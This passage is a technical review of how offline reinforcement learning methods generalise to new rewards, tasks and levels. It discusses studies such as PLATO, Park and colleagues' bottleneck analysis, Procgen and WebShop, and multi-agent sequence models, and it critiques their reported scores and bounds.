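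OGBench's "navigate" logs record movement through mazes and its "play" logs record the handling of objects, while the "explore" and "noisy" logs contain much poorer behaviour. None of them records an expert solving the five test tasks. DTD(λ) adds up rewards along the recorded sequences, so its results give some indication of how useful those sequences are. In the "scene" environment, it succeeds 76 per cent of the time with the play log and 6 per cent with the noisy one, whereas UHM succeeds 43 and 61 per cent of the time respectively. The noisy log must therefore contain a lot of information about how the objects respond, even though its sequences are poor examples to follow.

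In the standard tasks, the reward is new and the full route to the goal may be new too, but the log probably contains most of the individual movements. These tasks therefore mainly test stitching. Counting the logged episodes that already reach each goal would show how much stitching each task requires.

### Holding out part of a reward family

Another way to test generalisation is to train on some members of a reward family and test on others outside their range. Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, did this with an ant that had to run in a given direction. They divided the circle into 40 evenly spaced headings and trained on the 20 that face backwards, from 90 degrees up to but not including 270. They tested on ten within 45 degrees of straight ahead.

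If the headings start at 0 degrees, each test heading is 54 to 90 degrees from the nearest training heading. An ant that ran along the nearest training heading would keep about 30 per cent of its speed reward on average. This change is much larger than in the ant task with a 30-degree turn.

Offline meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on logs from several related tasks so that it can identify a new task from a small sample of labelled transitions. An encoder network turns this sample into a task vector, which the policy uses to choose actions. Jeong and colleagues argue that earlier work concentrated on better encoders and neglected the policy, which is trained only on task vectors within the range of the training tasks.

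Their method, PLATO, creates such vectors. It takes the vector of a training task and pushes it further from the average of all the training vectors. Ten learned models then simulate two to five steps of the resulting imaginary task, and the policy trains on these steps with a weight of

1 / (1 + λu)

where u measures how much the models disagree and λ sets the strength of the pessimism. If λ is 4 and u is 0.25, a step counts half as much as one on which the models agree. The value function learns only from logged transitions.

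The researchers compared PLATO with five methods that mainly differ in their encoders: Offline PEARL, FOCAL, CSRO, UNICORN and ER-TRL. PLATO had the highest average return on the held-out tasks in all eight families. Four of the families change the robot's weight or the ground's friction. The table shows the other four, which change the reward. Its last column gives a calculated return for a very simple behaviour.

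| Family | Training tasks | Held-out tasks | PLATO, training tasks | PLATO, held-out tasks | Best of the five others, held-out tasks | Simple behaviour, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, heading | Backwards | Forwards | 617 | 139 | 68 | About 200 for standing still |
| Humanoid, heading | Backwards | Forwards | 858 | 806 | 687 | About 1,000 for standing still |
| Ant, goal position | Distance 0.8 or 1.2, to the right | Distance 1.6, to the left | −215 | −472 | −480 | About −407 for standing still |
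| Cheetah, speed | 1.1 to 3.0 | 0.1 to 0.5 and 3.6 to 4.0 | −61 | −179 | −188 | About −160 for keeping to the nearest training speed |

The last column follows from the reward formulas and the episode length of 200 steps. The ant in the heading task, for example, receives a bonus of 1 for every step it survives, so standing still for an episode earns 200, minus small contact costs. The humanoid's bonus is 5 per step. The cheetah loses the difference between its speed and the target at every step. If it stays at the nearest training speed, that difference averages 0.8, a loss of 160 over the episode. Its actual return would be somewhat lower because of the control cost and the time needed to accelerate.

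Jeong and colleagues describe their returns as normalised, so this comparison holds only if the published figures are still plain sums of the rewards. Their sizes suggest they are. For instance, standing still would earn about −255 on the ant's training goals, and PLATO's −215 is modestly better.

On this reading, PLATO does better than its competitors outside the training range, but its scores are not evidence that it mastered the new tasks. The forward-running ant earns less reward than one that doesn't move. The humanoid's high score may come mostly from staying upright, which earns the same reward for every heading. The cheetah's score is about what we would expect if it treated each new target as the closest training target.

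The four tests also differ in what is new besides the reward. Running forwards is new behaviour for an ant whose training tasks all reward running backwards, though the logs may include some from its clumsy early movements. The cheetah passes through the slow target speeds whenever it accelerates from rest, so those states are familiar, but speeds near 4 are probably much rarer. The distant goals on the left require the other ant to visit places where none of its training tasks would send it.

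In another test, a robot arm had to move its hand to a point in space. Jeong and colleagues divided a box into 125 cells, trained on 20 near the centre and tested on 10 just outside them. PLATO succeeded 53 per cent of the time and FOCAL, the best of the others, 43 per cent. But the centres of neighbouring cells are 2, 4 or 5 centimetres apart, depending on the direction, and the arm succeeds if its hand is within 5 centimetres of the target. An arm that moved to the nearest training goal could therefore often succeed. At the corners of the box, no method succeeded more than 10 per cent of the time.

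For the ant's headings, PLATO's models disagreed more on every held-out task than on any training task. Their disagreement also had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the share of an expert's return that CSRO, trained without the imaginary tasks, failed to achieve. The distance between a task's vector and the average training vector had almost no correlation with that shortfall. Disagreement was therefore a useful warning here, whereas in *COMBO* the uncertainty estimate predicted the model's errors poorly.

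A method can do well on the training headings and poorly on the others. MerPO, a meta-learning method that extends COMBO, scored 678 on the training headings, more than PLATO, but 70 on the others, even though it could also train on data from the test task.

Instead of relabelling a single log, Jeong and colleagues trained a separate SAC agent for each heading and recorded up to 190,000 transitions at different stages of its training. They did the same for the held-out headings and drew the samples that identify each test task from those recordings. The samples therefore show an ant learning to run forwards, as well as the reward for doing so. PLATO's encoder is designed to ignore the recorded behaviour, but the test can't rule out that some information about it helps.

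Researchers could isolate the effect of the reward by collecting one log and relabelling it for the backward headings during training. They could then use states from the same log to identify each forward task, so that only the labels would change.

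## When a policy fails, which part of it failed?

A low score on a relabelled task does not show what went wrong. The agent may have misjudged the values of its actions under the new reward. Policy extraction, the step that turns values into actions, may have failed. Or the policy may act sensibly in the logged states but go wrong in a state that was not in the training data.

In the corridor with +1 for each step left and −1 for each step right, suppose the log contains moves in both directions from cells 3 through 7 but none from cells 1 or 2. From cell 4, the best policy goes left three times and earns +3.

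| What fails | What the agent does | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Value estimate | Values right above left, so goes right every time | −3 |
| Policy extraction | Values left above right, but copies the more common logged move and goes right every time | −3 |
| Behaviour in unfamiliar states | Goes left to cells 3 and 2, then turns back | +1 |

The first two agents score the same, so researchers have to examine the parts separately. They can check the values by resetting the simulator to cell 4, trying each action and letting a well-trained agent finish the episode. Going left is worth 3, and going right is worth 1 because the agent can then take two steps to the left. Estimates of 30 and 10 would be far off but harmless, since the policy only needs the correct ranking.

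To check policy extraction, researchers can keep the value function fixed and derive a second policy from it with a different method. If the second policy does much better, the values were good enough and the first extraction method was at fault. To check whether unfamiliar states caused the failure, they can compare the policy's mistakes in logged states with its mistakes in the states it visits during the test. These checks don't fully separate the causes, because the value function may also be wrong in cell 2. If the method uses a learned dynamics model, that can fail too.

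### Varying the data for each part

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, ran the extraction check on a large scale. They chose methods that finish learning the value function before training a policy, so they could train several policies from the same value function. They also varied the amount of data for value learning and policy training separately. If extra data raises the score when added to one stage but not the other, that stage is limiting the agent's performance.

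The study covers eight environments and 15,488 training runs. Two of the environments are relabelled tasks, in which agents use ExORL's exploratory walker and cheetah logs to learn to run. The others include the D4RL hopper and walker, a four-legged robot in a maze, and robot arms that move objects.

For the values, the researchers used IQL and a simpler method, SARSA, which estimates the return from continuing to act as the logged policy did. (On tasks with many possible goals, a method based on contrastive learning replaced SARSA.) They extracted policies in three ways. AWR is the weighted imitation method from the wrong-reward controls. DDPG+BC trains the policy to choose actions with high values, plus a term for imitation:

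maximise Q(s, μ(s)) + α log π(a | s)

Here μ(s) is the policy's average action, a is the logged action and α sets the strength of imitation. SfBC draws several actions from a behaviour-cloned policy and takes the one with the highest value. The scores below are averages over all combinations of data sizes.

| Environment | Value method | AWR | DDPG+BC | SfBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExORL walker | IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
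| ExORL walker | SARSA | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| ExORL cheetah | IQL | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| ExORL cheetah | SARSA | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| Kitchen | IQL | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Kitchen | SARSA | 79 | 83 | 73 |
| Large maze, fixed goal | IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Large maze, fixed goal | SARSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the ExORL walker, replacing AWR with DDPG+BC roughly doubled the score, while changing the value method made almost no difference. The exception is the maze, where routes are long and only the goal gives a reward. No extraction method scored above zero there with SARSA's values, so the values were the problem. DDPG+BC did at least about as well as AWR in 15 of the 16 pairs of environment and value method.

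These results may help explain Lambert and colleagues' puzzling walker scores. Their only offline method, CRR, also learns its policy by weighted imitation, so the scores may understate how good the exploratory data was.

Park and colleagues tuned the extraction setting separately for every combination of data sizes, so these scores depend on many trials in the test environment.

### How weighted imitation wastes good values

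AWR can only mix actions that are in the log. In the corridor, the logged pushes all lie between 0.2 and 1, so any weighted average of them does too. AWR therefore moves right even if the value function correctly gives a push of −1 the highest value. DDPG+BC can follow the slope of the value function from 0.2 through zero to negative pushes if the imitation term is weak enough. This helps on a relabelled task that requires new actions, but only if the value function is accurate outside the data.

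Park and colleagues give two further reasons. The first is that when AWR weights high values strongly, a few transitions can dominate training. A transition with a weight of e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a weight of e², so AWR may learn from only a small part of the log and overfit it. The second is that AWR's weights are always positive, so if a state occurs only once in the log, AWR learns to copy the action taken there, however bad it was.

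The recommendation to prefer DDPG+BC applies to continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints. If there are only a few possible actions, an agent can look up the value of each one and needs no separate policy network.

### Mistakes in the states a policy reaches

To test for the third possible failure, Park and colleagues compared each policy's actions with those of an expert. They measured the average squared difference on states in the training data, on states in held-out trajectories from the same log, and on states the policy visited when it ran. They then let IQL agents continue learning online in six D4RL tasks and tracked the three errors.

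In many of the tasks, only the error in visited states fell as the agent's performance improved. The other two errors often stayed flat. Park and colleagues conclude that current offline methods may already learn a policy that is about as good as the data allow in familiar states, and that the main difficulty is often acting well in new ones.

The flat errors are weaker evidence than they look. An agent learning online collects data only in the states it visits, so its errors in logged states it no longer visits are unlikely to fall much. An error can also be flat but large. Mistakes in visited states were likely to predict the score best anyway, since mistakes elsewhere cannot affect it. The agents also used AWR, so some of their errors may have come from policy extraction.

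A smaller experiment isolates the third failure better, because it involves no value function. Park and colleagues trained behaviour cloning to reach goals in a maze, once with the robot's ordinary x and y coordinates and once with each coordinate replaced by 32 numbers. Each number changes smoothly from −1 to 1 around a different point in the maze. Both inputs contain the same information, and the two policies had nearly identical errors on training and held-out data. But the policy trained with the second input made smaller errors in the states it visited and performed much better.

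The researchers also tried two remedies. When they added more noise to the actions of an expert collecting data, the log covered more states and performance generally improved, although the logged actions were worse. The other remedy adjusts each action during the test:

a ← a + β∇ₐQ(s, a)

Moving the action a small step in the direction that raises its estimated value, without changing the value function, improved scores on many tasks. Those value functions therefore contained useful information that the policies had missed. Since these policies also came from AWR, it is unclear how much of the gain was due to unfamiliar states.

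All six tasks used to measure the errors kept their original rewards. Measuring them on the jumping cheetah would require an expert agent trained online with the jumping reward. If an offline policy already disagreed with that expert in ordinary running states, its errors would have started before it reached any new states.

### New levels with the same reward

Park and colleagues tested their agents in the environments that had produced the data, whereas *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) tested agents in new ones. Its main benchmark, Procgen, consists of 16 two-dimensional video games with computer-generated levels. For each game, the researchers trained agents on data from 200 levels, chose settings using 50 others, and tested on 100 more. The levels differ in layout and dynamics but share a reward function, whereas relabelling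 changes only the reward function.

The researchers compared behaviour cloning with BCQ, CQL, IQL, Decision Transformer and a version of cloning that sees the whole episode so far. When trained on a million expert transitions, plain behaviour cloning scored highest on both the training levels and the new ones. Every offline method scored below PPO, a standard algorithm that learned online.

Expert data favour imitation, so the researchers repeated the test with a log that was half expert data and half data from a policy about half as good. Cloning still performed best. The reinforcement learning methods were already behind cloning on the training levels, and performance dropped by a similar amount for all methods on new levels.

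A faulty implementation was probably not the cause, since the reinforcement learning methods matched or beat cloning in most games when Mediratta and colleagues trained and tested on a single level with mixed data. Their difficulty began when the data came from many levels at once.

This conflicts with the view that offline methods already do well in familiar states, but differences between the setups could explain the conflict. Most of Park and colleagues' agents received exact measurements of one robot or maze, while a Procgen agent has to learn 200 levels from images. Mediratta and colleagues say that methods in such settings usually don't fully fit even the training tasks. The two studies also measure familiarity differently, since an agent can reach a state missing from its log without leaving a training level.

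Both found that broader data helps. Mediratta and colleagues kept the total at a million transitions and raised the number of training levels from 200 to 100,000, which cut the average from 5,000 transitions per level to 10. Scores on training levels changed little, but scores on new levels rose substantially. Ten times as much expert data from the same 200 levels brought only a slight improvement. When they sampled data from a policy's whole training history, all the methods did poorly, even on the training levels and with as many as 10 million transitions.

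Cloning's lead on new Procgen levels does not carry over to a task like the jumping cheetah. The expert's behaviour still earns the reward in a new level, but copying a running cheetah does not make it jump. The difficulty of learning values from varied data may carry over to such tasks, especially when an agent has to learn from many relabelled tasks at once.

### When the instruction changes the reward

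A second benchmark in the same study does change the reward. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent reads a description of a product and must find and buy it. The site works the same way every time, but the purchase that earns the reward depends on the description. The agents learned from 452 human sessions, minus those set aside for choosing settings, and the test used 500 new descriptions.

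Cloning again had the highest average score on new descriptions, ahead of CQL and BCQ. It also had the highest rate of completely correct purchases, although BCQ had been slightly ahead on the training descriptions.

Each session in the WebShop log shows someone following the description they had been given. Cloning can therefore learn to search for whatever the description specifies, which remains useful when the description is new. In a relabelled task, the logged behaviour no longer matches the reward. The equivalent in WebShop would be to pair a session in which someone bought a blue foot grinder with a request for a white speaker. An agent that imitated such sessions would learn to buy the wrong things.

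### The amount of pessimism and where it falls

Too much pessimism may be one reason a policy generalises poorly. *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that methods which learn only from logged actions seem too conservative when the data lack the best actions. However, Weltevrede and colleagues prove that behaviour can remain optimal in unseen versions of a task even with unlimited pessimism, and their experiments show how this works.

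In their environment, a robot arm has to bring its hand to the centre of a circle, and its shoulder can sit anywhere on the edge. The network learned from four shoulder positions, 90 degrees apart, and the test covered the full circle. The researchers gave the network the values to learn instead of having it estimate them from a log, so any failure at a new position came from generalisation and not from ordinary value learning. They had lowered some of these values, either in the same way at all four positions or in a way that broke the symmetry. The table gives the average test returns over 50 runs.

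| Largest reduction in value | Symmetric | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

Symmetric pessimism helped, perhaps because it widened the gap between the best action and the others, making their ranking harder to change. In the last asymmetric case, the return at the training positions also fell, to 0.51, so new positions don't account for all of that failure.

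A second experiment used real offline learning. IQL, trained on mixed-quality data from one shoulder position, reached a return of 0.34 on the full circle. Adding copies of the data rotated by multiples of 90 degrees raised this to 0.68. Penalising the policy for responding differently to a state and its rotated copy raised it to 0.96. Both changes affected only how the policy learned, so the value function had been good enough, and the policy had failed to apply what it learned to new positions. This agrees with Park and colleagues' conclusion, though the evidence comes from one simulated arm with a symmetry known in advance.

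Researchers disagree about pessimism partly because they are studying different problems. Weltevrede and colleagues point out that work on milder pessimism mostly concerns actions near the edge of the data in one environment, while their own results concern new versions of a task. A relabelled task usually resembles the first problem, because the environment is the same and doing well under the new reward may require actions that are missing from the log.

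Symmetry could still help with some new rewards. On a floor that is the same in every direction, researchers could rotate the ant's logged transitions by 30 degrees and recompute the rewards. Data from an ant running straight ahead would then show it running in the target direction. No comparable rotation turns data from a running cheetah into data from a jumping one.

### Offline methods that beat cloning

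*Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for teams of agents. Its four environments involve robots fetching shelves in a warehouse (RWARE), agents collecting food (LBF), agents drawing paths that must not block one another (Connector) and simulated combat (SMAX). Each new task changes features such as the layout or the number of agents, but not the aim.

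The logs contain behaviour from all stages of an online agent's training. The researchers used the same underlying network to compare cloning, CQL and Oryx, an offline method designed for teams. A score of 1 equals the return the online agent achieved on the task.

| Method | RWARE | LBF | Connector | SMAX | All test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oryx | 0.587 | 0.803 | 0.852 | 0.73 | 0.752 |
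| CQL | 0.620 | 0.562 | 0.668 | 0.89 | 0.697 |
| Cloning | 0.415 | 0.797 | 0.775 | 0.88 | 0.718 |

An offline reinforcement learning method scores highest in every environment, but the best method varies, and CQL scores below cloning over all tasks. The leads on LBF and SMAX are no larger than the standard errors. Both methods clearly beat cloning on RWARE, but only Oryx does so on Connector. These results don't fully support the paper's claim that its offline methods consistently outperform cloning.

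Mediratta and colleagues found that cloning led on a mixed Procgen log as well as on expert data. Hidaoui and colleagues overlook the mixed log when they suggest that their own results differ because the earlier study used only expert data. Data quality may still matter, since cloning did worst on the RWARE logs, which were the most varied. But Oryx also beat cloning on Connector's logs, which consist largely of expert behaviour.

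Other differences could matter as much. The multi-agent models learned from 5 to 10 tasks per environment instead of 200 levels. Hidaoui and colleagues also sampled every task equally in each training batch and changed how CQL and Oryx learn values, so that tasks with large rewards would not dominate. These measures are aimed at learning from many tasks at once, which is where the Procgen methods fell behind. Running CQL on Procgen with and without them would test whether they matter.

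In both studies, policies generalised better when trained on more varied data. Training on several tasks instead of one multiplied the average score on new tasks by 5.4 in RWARE and by 1.3 in LBF. Adding more transitions from the same RWARE tasks improved the training score but barely improved the score on new tasks. Larger networks improved both scores.

Hidaoui and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a policy can fall below the best possible return on a new task:

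shortfall ≤ training error + 2L × distance to the nearest training task

L limits how quickly a policy's return can change with distance. If only the reward changes, the distance is the largest difference between the old and new rewards for any state and action. Suppose the old reward in the corridor was +1 for right and −1 for left. Reversing it gives a distance of 2. L is 3 over three undiscounted moves, so the bound is 12 even with no training error, while the largest possible shortfall is 6, the difference between +3 and −3.

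The bound therefore guarantees nothing for a change this large. It also applies only to a policy that keeps acting as before, whereas an agent on a relabelled task learns from the new rewards and may do much better.
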